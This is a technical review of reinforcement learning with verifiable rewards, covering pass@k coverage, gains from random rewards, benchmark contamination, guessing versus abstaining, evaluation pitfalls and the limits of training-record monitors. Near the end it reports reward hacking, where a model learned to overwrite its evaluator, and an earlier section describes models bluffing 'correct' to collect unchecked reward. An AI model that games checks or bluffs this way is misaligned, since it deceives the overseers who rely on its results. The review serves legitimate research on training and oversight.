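On a single problem, pass@k depends only on the total probability of correct answers. If a policy drops one of two correct methods and shifts that probability to the other, it loses variety, but its pass@k on that problem doesn't fall. So coverage can't fall just because common accepted answers crowd out rare ones. The total probability of correct answers has to drop on some problems. Training on a problem raises its own pass rate on average, so much of the drop probably comes from updates on other problems.

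*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) describes how a correct solution can become too improbable to sample before it has earned much reward. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight rollouts fail in 66% of groups, and those groups do nothing to reinforce the correct solution. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems change the shared parameters and strengthen the methods that work there, which may make the rare solution even less likely.

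Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, model this with a policy that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. With a vanishingly small KL penalty, training keeps only the strategies that work on the most training problems, counting similar problems more heavily, and leaves those strategies in their original proportions. A new problem becomes unsolvable if it needs a strategy that training removed, but easier if it needs an initially rare strategy that training kept. Training can therefore reduce coverage on one benchmark and increase it on another.

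Cheng and colleagues also looked for this shift in real solutions. They had Qwen3-14B answer each of 240 questions 16 times before training on mathematics and 16 times after, then used a language model to group the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model's answers used three methods, while all 16 of the trained model's answers used binary search.

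Loss of variety also shows up as lower entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces severe falls in entropy mainly to tokens with positive advantages. This makes sense because raising the probability of an answer the policy already favours leaves less for everything else. The paper also found that the clipping threshold, the reuse of rollouts from an older policy and the variety of the training data affect how entropy changes.

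### The case that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started a dispute over whether RLVR teaches models anything new. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts per problem.

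To see how the gap develops, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others.

| GRPO steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

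Between steps 150 and 450, the pass rate on training problems rose by 16.4 points. On the test problems, pass@1 rose by only 3.2 points, and pass@256 fell by 4.4 points, or about 36 problems. Someone watching only the training pass rate would have seen steady improvement and missed the drop in pass@256.

Over the first 150 steps, pass@1 on the test problems more than doubled, while pass@256 hardly changed. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, three (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) finished slightly above the original model's pass@256, at 69.2% to 69.7%. The pass rate can therefore rise without reducing coverage, at least in a short run.

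Yue and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the original model sets the limit of what current RLVR can achieve. On AIME 2024, their original 7B model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RLVR-trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. A model trained on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 did better than its original at every k, so pass@k can detect new ability. Yue and colleagues also tested whether low entropy explained the RLVR-trained model's result. They sampled from it at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, until its entropy matched the original's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original model's.

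A small net change can hide much larger gains and losses. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that a model trained with GRPO could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems the original model could solve, and newly solved 5.4%. Zhou argues that the losses occur on "boundary" problems, which the original model solves less than 10% of the time but would probably solve given 256 attempts. Pass@256 fell by an average of 39 points on these problems, but by less than one point overall.

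Zhou's numbers may be unreliable, however. The scores for the original model and the first GRPO run match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal on both benchmarks, at pass@1 and pass@256, even though the two papers describe different training settings. Zhou also reports an average of 654 lost boundary problems but only 201 lost problems in total, so the two figures can't describe the same set. The arithmetic still supports the explanation of how rare solutions disappear, but the experiment shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

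### Too much training on solved problems

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept that coverage often falls but dispute what this shows about learning in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes through the data (epochs), with eight rollouts per problem. The table shows the model's average scores on two harder benchmarks, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench.

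| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After 5 epochs | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 epochs | 37.7% | 70.6% |

Pass@1 made almost all of its gain in the first five epochs, while pass@256 took about half of its loss. Over the remaining fifteen epochs, pass@256 fell the rest of the way and pass@1 barely improved, although the success rate on training problems rose from 69% to 77%. By the end, problems the model solved in seven or eight of eight attempts made up 64% of the training batches, up from 16% at the start.

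Yuan and colleagues explain this by how pass@k depends on the pass rate p. A small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much, a factor that is large when p is near zero and shrinks very quickly as p grows. At a pass rate of one in eight, the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about one in 700 trillion, so more training on that problem can barely improve its pass@256. A problem solved once in eight rollouts may have a true pass rate much lower than one in eight, but even when Yuan and colleagues allow for this, 97% of the possible benefit comes from problems where all eight rollouts failed. Updates on all other problems mostly sharpen the policy, which Yuan and colleagues call overtraining.

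They tested the idea by training separate models, updating each only on problems with zero, one, four or eight passes. Updating on problems with zero passes raised pass@256 above the original model's level on both harder benchmarks. Updating on problems with more passes tended to lower it, more so as the number of passes rose.

Training could succeed on zero-pass problems because this experiment gave every wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average. GRPO subtracts that average, so it learns nothing from a group that fails completely. Here, such a group made all eight answers less likely. The policy had no correct answers to imitate, but discouraging its usual mistakes presumably left more probability for other attempts, some of which were right. The policy could also already solve many of these problems occasionally, since a policy that solves a problem 5% of the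 time still gets zero out of eight in two-thirds of groups. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the choice of problems determines whether coverage falls, but weaker evidence that the model learned new kinds of reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues also tracked individual problems through ordinary training. Of 976 held-out problems, the original model failed 265 in all 256 attempts, and the trained model solved 38 of those. But it failed 152 of the 711 that the original had solved. If training had changed nothing, chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so the net loss of 114 looks real. The gains are less certain, because only three of the 38 newly solved problems had five or more correct answers out of 256, the point at which chance becomes an unlikely explanation for a given problem. These results all come from single runs of one 7B model.

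### Runs in which coverage grew

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model with a trillion parameters, the largest in the dispute. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They describe this as a discovery phase followed by a sharpening phase, and suggest that each side of the dispute has been looking at one phase.

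This is the best evidence that RLVR can widen coverage in a large model, although some of the early rise may have simpler causes. The pretrained model rarely wrote out its reasoning step by step, and the limit on answer length increased from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens during this stage. The longer limit alone may have made some problems that need long solutions solvable. Tang and colleagues believe that knowledge acquired in pretraining sets a rigid upper bound, so they disagree with Yue and colleagues less than their terminology suggests.

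In most of Cheng and colleagues' comparisons, especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell. But on BoxNet, a task that Qwen3-14B rarely solved before training, the model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 rose from 34.0% to 51.0%. A Gemma model also gained coverage on BoxNet, even though its pass@1 fell. Adding 5,000 programming problems to a training set of 48,000 mathematics problems reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on CodeContests, a programming benchmark.

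Cheng and colleagues found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. The original model may already have been able to use these methods, since a method it uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time. Even a large rise in pass@1024 could come from sharpening. If training raises a problem's pass rate from one in 2,000 to one in 200, its pass@1024 rises from 40% to 99%, even though the original model could already solve the problem.

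Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested 13 checkpoints of a small OLMo model. Accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. The rise in pass@256 could count as expansion, but Bangera and Gupta emphasise that the model could already solve 94.5% of the problems given enough attempts, and they call the change sharpening. They also trained simple classifiers to detect planted reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity, and these worked about equally well at every checkpoint.

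Whether a solution was "already there" before training has no sharp answer, because a language model gives almost every text some probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. The claim that training adds nothing new therefore depends on how many attempts one allows. It is easier to answer how coverage changes at a stated k on stated problems. On the evidence so far, coverage tends to grow where success was very rare and training favours the method needed, and to shrink where the model could already solve many problems occasionally and training goes on for a long time.

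### Lucky guesses at large k

Given enough attempts, a model can get a problem right by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a pass@1 of 0.1% but a pass@1024 of 64%. A model whose answers vary widely is more likely to guess correctly than one that keeps giving the same wrong answer. Some of the original models' advantage at large k could therefore come from luck.

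*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* proposes CoT-Pass@K as a remedy. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. An attempt counts only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. The estimator is unchanged, except that c is now the number of attempts that meet both conditions.

The paper compared Qwen2.5-32B with the version that *DAPO* trained. The original model caught up on ordinary pass@k as k grew, but the trained model stayed well ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on the easier benchmarks MATH-500 and AMC23, where the original model could find a properly reasoned solution within a few attempts. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes physics problems and answers in many forms.

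An 8-billion-parameter language model judged the reasoning, because there were too many solutions for people to read. The researchers had it check each solution several times and combined its verdicts in three ways, from requiring one approval to requiring all of them. They also checked some of the hardest cases by hand. At large k, the judge's mistakes matter more, as lucky guesses do, because one wrongly approved solution among 1,024 is enough to count a problem as solved. Wrong approvals should mostly raise the original model's score, since it reaches more right answers through bad reasoning, and that would make the reported gap too small. Wrong rejections could make the gap too large if the judge is biased toward the trained model's writing style.

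Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some solutions themselves. For each grade-school problem that a model solved less than 5% of the time, they looked for at least one properly reasoned solution. The original model had one for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On similarly hard AIME 2024 problems, the counts were five of six and four of six. They found the same crossover in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test, although some wrong programs pass incomplete tests.

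Luck therefore probably explains some, but not all, of the crossover on contests with short numerical answers. Comparisons at moderate k on problems with hard-to-guess answers are more trustworthy than pass@1024 on AIME.

The practical value of coverage depends on having a way to identify the correct answer. A programmer with good tests or a mathematician with a proof checker can use a single correct answer among 256 samples, but a person who asks only once has a pass@1 chance of getting a correct answer. Coverage also matters for later training because GRPO can only reinforce correct answers that the policy still produces.

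### Training for pass@k directly

Two training adjustments have done little to protect coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly. They also tried a small KL penalty, which should have kept the policy closer to the original model. The penalty left pass@1 about the same but greatly reduced pass@128.

Another option is to make pass@k the training objective. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) explains that this multiplies the ordinary update for each problem by a weight proportional to the chance that k − 1 other attempts would all fail. Problems that the policy often solves therefore get very little weight. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines pass@k for all values of k, weighting each by 1/k, so the ordinary update for a problem with pass rate p is multiplied by 1/p. The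 table compares how much each objective increases when the pass rate rises slightly.

| Pass rate on the problem | Weight for pass@1 | Weight for pass@16 | Weight for maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 13.8 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.0005 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | almost 0 | 1.1 |

In the example with two problems, training for pass@16 would put almost all the weight on the problem with a 10% pass rate, rather than the one at 90%. This should reduce what *POPE* (2026) calls ray interference, where progress on problems that already earn rewards competes with progress on new ones. But the weight multiplies an update that needs at least one correct rollout, so if all eight rollouts fail, pass@k training has nothing to reinforce.

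*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives formulas that replace each rollout's reward so that ordinary training software can optimise pass@k. It reports that this preserves variety and lets the policy solve more problems. The method also works with graded rewards, where it aims to maximise the best score among k attempts. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) adjusts the advantage estimates so that they average zero, as in GRPO, to make training more stable.

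Training for one value of k does not guarantee the best result at that k. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* found that its mixed objective consistently beat ordinary training at pass@1, which is what ordinary training optimises. The paper tentatively suggests that the mixture makes better use of the available signal. This would fit the table, since the pass@16 objective gives almost no weight to problems that the policy solves half the time, while the mixture gives some weight to every problem.

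Yuan and colleagues kept the ordinary objective but changed which problems it applies to. Their method estimates how much an update on each problem could still raise pass@16. Problems with no passes out of eight receive 67% of the weight, those with one pass receive 23%, and those with four or more receive none. The method also reduces the weight of correct answers relative to wrong ones. On OlympiadBench, it kept pass@256 at the original model's 78.5%, while ordinary training lowered it to 68.7%. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, although that is only three more problems out of 30. However, the method's pass@1 on OlympiadBench was lower than GRPO's, at 37.1% compared with 39.6%.

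Stopping training early can help preserve pass@256 without a new algorithm. In a run that already gave correct answers less weight, pass@256 on MinervaMath was 79.4% after 5 epochs and 77.9% after 20, while pass@1 was 36.0% after 5 epochs and 38.9% after 20. Choosing when to stop requires measuring pass@256 on held-out problems, which takes hundreds of samples per problem. The training pass rate can't replace this measurement.

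## Correct answers that do not show the intended ability

Accuracy on new problems can rise without training having built the ability the developer wanted, even if the verifier judges every answer correctly. The model may have recalled an answer, guessed it or reached it through invalid steps. Its score may also rise because it formats its answers better, or because researchers tested it under more generous conditions after training than before.

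### Gains from random rewards

Test scores can rise a lot even when the rewards contain no information about the answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, varying only the reward between them. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward during training | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 points |
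| Matching the original model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| Matching a most common answer that was wrong | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

In the coin-toss run, the training pass rate stayed near 50% by design, so it did not reflect the rise in test accuracy. If the training procedure alone can add 21.4 points, the verdicts may account for only the other 7.7 points gained in the run with correct rewards.

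The gains from random and wrong rewards did not carry over to Llama and OLMo models. Even for Qwen, they were much smaller on AIME 2025, a contest written after the models' training data ends. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on that contest, and the other rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Random rewards can help even though they do not, on average, push the model towards correct answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so it penalises about as many correct answers as it reinforces, even when most of the rewarded answers are correct. Researchers have proposed three explanations for the gains: the clipping rule, leaked test questions and the strength of the model.

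### Clipping and existing habits

Before training, 65% of Qwen's MATH-500 solutions contained Python code. The model had no way to run the code, so it made up the output. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%. Shao and colleagues also made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python," which raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

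Shao and colleagues use GRPO's clipping rule to explain why random rewards would strengthen a habit the model already has. Under a common setting, the rule stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its old value. A token at 50% can gain ten percentage points before reaching that limit, while a token at 1% can gain only 0.2. Clipping could therefore leave a net push towards what the model already tends to write. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, although some runs improved by chance. They proposed clipping as a hypothesis in June 2025 and presented it as the explanation in a February 2026 revision.

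Chen, Li and colleagues (*Exploration vs Exploitation*, 2025) repeated the experiment with the same settings and got a different result. Several runs without clipping improved, while some with clipping declined. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because under random rewards the ordinary part averages to zero, whereas a small bias that always points the same way can add up.

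*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes that clipping drives random-reward gains in many model families by making the policy's output less varied. Chen and colleagues confirmed that clipping reduced variety. But accuracy also rose in their runs without clipping, where variety increased, so reduced variety can't be the only cause of the gains.

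### Leaked test questions

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions, often with their solutions, were in the data a model learned from before reinforcement learning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for contamination by giving models the first 60% of each problem and checking whether they completed the rest word for word.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
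|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in larger and newer Qwen models, including Qwen3-14B. As a control, they tested factual questions unrelated to mathematics. Qwen models had no consistent advantage on these, so the pattern is not just due to Qwen being unusually good at guessing how a question ends.

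Wu and colleagues tested whether random rewards work without leakage by generating new arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations. On these, correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily, random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly made the model worse. They concluded that contamination, not mathematical strength, explained the earlier gains. But long decimal calculations differ from MATH-500 problems in other ways besides being new. Random rewards may help only on problems that a model already handles well, which could also explain why they gave no reliable gain here.

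In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of recall inside the model. As Qwen trained on incorrect rewards, it assigned higher probability to the correct answers of MATH-500 problems but lower probability to the full text, including the questions. Llama assigned lower probability to both. Strengthening or weakening certain neurons in Qwen also raised or lowered its scores on benchmarks the researchers considered contaminated.

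These results are consistent with recall, but Yan and colleagues partly assumed recall in their analysis. They treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. They also chose MinervaMath as one of their two main cases because its score had risen sharply, although Qwen could complete almost none of the benchmark's truncated problems. Recall of stored answers can't explain everything, since Shao and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate on familiar problems with changed numbers.

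### Model strength and the newest test

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards do less harm to models that are already mostly right. Suppose n of a group's G answers are correct. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, correct rewards would give those answers a total advantage of

n(G − n) / G

Random rewards give correct answers zero advantage on average, so the training signal those answers would get from accurate rewards is lost. With 16 rollouts, the loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when either 14 or only two are correct. The formula helps explain why strong models stay stable under random rewards, but not why they improve, since even a small loss adds no useful signal.

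Their experiments suggest that stronger models gain more from random rewards. Without clipping, a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training, before the run broke down. It also improved with clipping, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain as much. These results don't rule out contamination, because Chen and colleagues report signs of it on MATH-500 in both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1.

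In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided leaked questions by generating arithmetic word problems. They used correct or random rewards to train versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its development. The version from the end of ordinary pretraining initially solved 2.5% of the problems. On average, correct rewards added 79.5 percentage points to its score and random rewards added 4.3. A version saved shortly into the next stage, which used more task-focused text, started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards. Leaked answers therefore can't fully explain the gains from random rewards.

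In another experiment, they trained these two versions on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. The later version gained 13.7 points on one set of answers and 4.5 on the other, while the earlier version gained 2.9 and 0.6. The share of correct answers that earned rewards was the same for both versions, so the difference in gains came from the model itself.

A slightly later version started at 20.5%. When Mao and colleagues replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and the answer format, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run rose above 23%. The model can't learn arithmetic from meaningless questions, so training must have made it use an existing ability more reliably. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have learned a better way of producing its answers.

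Random rewards are still not a dependable training method. Four of the eight runs produced most of the 26.8-point gain. Across 12 versions from that stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three. A developer who picks the best of several runs by test score is also using the correct answers, even if the rewards do not depend on them.

### Invalid steps behind correct answers

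Even when the model has not seen the answer before, the steps leading to it may be invalid. Rewarding only the answer can make such reasoning more or less common, depending on how often it gives the right answer. Suppose a policy uses a sound method on half its rollouts and a shortcut on the other half, and the sound method is right 90% of the time. The shortcut can then become more common if it is right more than 90% of the time.

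| Shortcut | How often it is right | Share of correct answers that used it | Effect of training on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a four-digit number | almost never | almost 0% | Less common |
| Guessing yes or no | 50% | 36% | Less common |
| Recalling a leaked answer | 100% | 53% | More common |

The last row connects invalid reasoning to contamination. If a model remembers the answers to its training problems, recalling them earns more reward than careful reasoning that sometimes goes wrong, even when the verifier is accurate.

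*FAPO* found that flawed steps persist in solutions with correct answers, while the CoT-Pass@K results suggest that training can also make sound solutions more common. These studies used different problems and graders, so their results do not establish a single trend.

The share of Qwen's solutions that contain Python code is a rough measure of one questionable step, inventing program output. With random rewards, this share kept growing. With correct rewards, it rose sharply at first, then gradually fell as the model became better at solving problems in words. Correct rewards therefore seem to have eventually reduced the habit, though a short run would have shown only the increase. Invented output is not always bad reasoning, since if the model works out the result of a calculation correctly, the only false part may be the suggestion that a computer did it.

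When the steps are rewarded directly, a model can gain reward through its wording instead of its logic. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a policy trained against a process reward model lost 43% of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its answers. Tu and colleagues point out that a written explanation may also differ from the computation that produced the answer. Even a flawless solution is therefore incomplete evidence of how the model reached its answer.

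### Why the usual reward favours guessing

A model that does not know an answer could say so, but a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else gives it no reason to. If its best guess is right with probability p, the expected rewards are

answering: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

saying "I don't know": 0

Guessing is better than answering "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. In the divisor example, "I don't know" would get the same advantage as a wrong number, −0.58. Two models can also have the same pass rate when one guesses on every hard problem and the other outputs "I don't know".

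Tu and colleagues compared models on factual questions. The table gives the number of questions each model left unanswered, its accuracy on the questions that all models of its size attempted, and its calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| Model | Unanswered | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
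| 32B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| 32B model trained with reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

Both reasoning models based on Qwen attempted almost every question without becoming more accurate. Reinforcement learning isn't necessary for this change, since a model trained only to imitate R1's solutions shows it too, though that model may have learned it from R1. DeepSeek-R1 also answered far more questions than DeepSeek-V3, but it was more accurate and better calibrated, so fewer abstentions do not always mean worse calibration.

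An obvious fix is to charge a penalty λ for wrong answers. Answering then earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is better than abstaining only if

p > λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3, when it is more than 75% sure.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tried penalising wrong answers when training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school maths, where the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. At that accuracy, a penalty above about 2.3 makes abstaining on everything better than answering everything. With a penalty of about 2.9, the model kept answering. With a penalty of about 9, it learned to say "I don't know" to nearly every problem in both runs. Ideally, it would still have answered the problems on which it was more than 90% sure. Users can't tell which answers to trust from either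 behaviour.

The same trade-off appears in a task where the model judges whether a program has a bug. The model can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm, or it can answer "correct", which is rewarded without a check. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that earns b for certain, while an honest attempt to find a failing input earns r with probability p. The simple prediction is that the model will keep making honest attempts if pr is greater than b.

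The researchers tested this in seven settings, including code, logic puzzles and the maths problems above. No run with pr above b collapsed. Some runs with pr slightly below b recovered, because training made the model's honest attempts succeed more often. To check this explanation, the researchers ran versions that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with probability equal to the model's original success rate. In nine matched pairs with pr below b, five of the runs with a real checker stayed honest and two ended in between, while all nine runs with random rewards collapsed.

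Raising the reward for honest work also has limits. When pr was three times b, two code models began calling correct programs buggy, and the share of correct programs they recognised fell from 80% to 45% in one model and from 74% to 52% in the other. In the logic task, it worked better to start with a high reward and cut it once the model had improved. The boundary also depends on the algorithm, because these runs left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would shift it.

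Another option is to reward accurate confidence. Suppose the model states a confidence c with each answer, and the reward is 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right and −c² if it is wrong. This applies the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts. The expected reward is

2pc − c²

which is highest when c equals p. The model does best by stating its true chance of being right, and its reward then averages p², so it still benefits from becoming more accurate. Unlike a fixed penalty, this doesn't require the developer to choose in advance how sure the model must be. Tu and colleagues instead recommend adding a separate reward for appropriate refusals late in training, and slowing or stopping a run when calibration worsens, even if the pass rate is still rising.

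### Testing choices that inflate gains

Even when a model has improved, the measured gain depends on how researchers test it. Tu and colleagues retested published models with the same prompts and verifier, averaging results over 32 attempts per problem.

| Model | Test | Published score | Retested score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 39.3% | 31.5% |
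| DeepScaleR-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 43.1% | 38.5% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Polaris-7B | AMC 2023 | 89.0% | 93.6% |

The published score was higher in eight of their 14 comparisons and lower in six, so the errors do not all favour the trained model. Some of the difference is due to chance. AIME has only 30 problems, and Tu and colleagues estimate that random seeds and sampling settings alone can move a score by 3 to 5 points.

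Unequal numbers of attempts are a more serious problem. A model with a pass@1 of 30% on a problem has a pass@5 of 83%, so comparing the original model's pass@1 with the trained model's pass@5 would show a 53-point gain even if training had changed nothing. Tu and colleagues also blame inflated scores on averaging over 64 attempts, but this seems mistaken because averaging makes a pass rate more precise without raising its expected value. The gap for STILL-3 must therefore have another cause, such as a different prompt or sampling setting.

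A weak baseline can exaggerate the gain from training, just as a generous final test can. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat format greatly lowered the original model's MATH-500 score. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the performance the model already had without that format. Shao and colleagues found that even irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt could considerably improve the model's score before reinforcement learning.

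Answer extraction can also distort the comparison. Gupta and Joshi report that it can shift scores on MATH problems by up to 10 points. Suppose the original model solves 60% of problems but puts only 70% of its correct answers in the required box. A strict extractor scores it at 42%. If the trained model solves 62% and always uses the box, the measured gain is 20 points, although the real gain is only 2. A lenient extractor that accepts the correct number anywhere in the text avoids this problem, but a model can then raise its score by writing longer solutions that mention more numbers.

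Reading a sample of both models' answers by hand can reveal which error an extractor makes. Tu and colleagues also recommend equal numbers of attempts at several values of k, at least three training seeds, and a test set newer than the model's data. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* adds two controls: repeating the experiment on different model families and including a run with spurious rewards. If random rewards produce most of the gain, the verifier's verdicts probably did not cause it.

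The simplest control is to check the original model's score, which requires no further training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, compared the starting scores reported in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models. They argue that a model whose reasoning has improved should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt.

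## What the training record cannot show, and what outside checks add

Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor using only the training record can guarantee to detect that a verifier is accepting wrong answers. This holds even if the record contains everything the run produced, including every problem, rollout, verdict, gradient and version of the policy. Information about which answers are correct has to come from outside the record, and the possible sources differ in the resources they require and the errors they catch.

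### Two truths behind one record

Suppose a coding problem asks for a program to sort customers by age, and no two customers in the tests are the same age. The policy writes two kinds of passing program. Program A keeps customers of the same age in their original order, and program B reverses them. The tests accept both, but the user may want only one.

Suppose two training runs start from the same policy and use the same random numbers, but only program A is correct in the first run and only program B is correct in the second. Both runs draw the same problem and sample the same rollouts. The tests return the same verdicts, so GRPO makes the same update. Every later step therefore also starts from the same policy in both runs, and the two records are identical however long the runs last.

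A monitor that reads only the record must therefore give the same answer for both runs. If it labels program B wrong, it is right about the first run and mistaken about the second. Guessing at random does not solve this, because the chances of error in the two cases add up to one, so at least one is 50% or more. Adding the information that exactly one program is wrong does not help either. The monitor also cannot reliably detect whether any false positives exist. The record would look the same if both programs were correct, so the monitor would raise a false alarm in that case exactly as often as it raises a true one when program B is wrong.

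The same argument applies to a controller, which is any rule that adjusts the updates to make accepted errors rarer without making correct answers rarer. If only program A is correct, the controller must make B rarer without making A rarer, and if only B is correct, it must do the reverse. The training record is the same in both cases, so the controller makes the same adjustment, which fails in at least one of them.

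Common penalties are controllers of this kind. A KL penalty can limit how far the probability of accepted errors moves from its value in the reference model. The limit is √(D/2), where D is the KL divergence, so a divergence of 0.02 lets the probability rise or fall by up to 10 percentage points. In a simulation, Moya and colleagues tried a penalty that discourages steep reward gradients and scored the same runs under two opposite assumptions about which accepted answers were correct. No penalty strength reduced errors without losing correct answers under both assumptions, and strengthening the penalty only changed which assumption it worked better under.

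### Why knowledge of the task still helps

The proofs assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer. Without this assumption, the monitor would still fail, because the two runs above would still be possible. The more important assumption is that any accepted answer might be wrong. Someone who has read the customer's specification knows whether ties matter, and someone who can factor 360 knows that it has 24 divisors. Such knowledge rules out one of the two truths, so the argument no longer applies.

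Some monitors may therefore still work under this result, but a monitor needs some information about what a correct answer looks like, which reward curves, entropy and gradient sizes can't provide. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that adds a little of this information. Researchers used pairs of contrasting sentences to find a pattern of internal activity that accompanies shortcuts, then reduced the advantage of rollouts that showed it. The cheating rate of Phi-4-mini, the model that had learned to overwrite its evaluator, fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and its pass@1 on programming problems rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.

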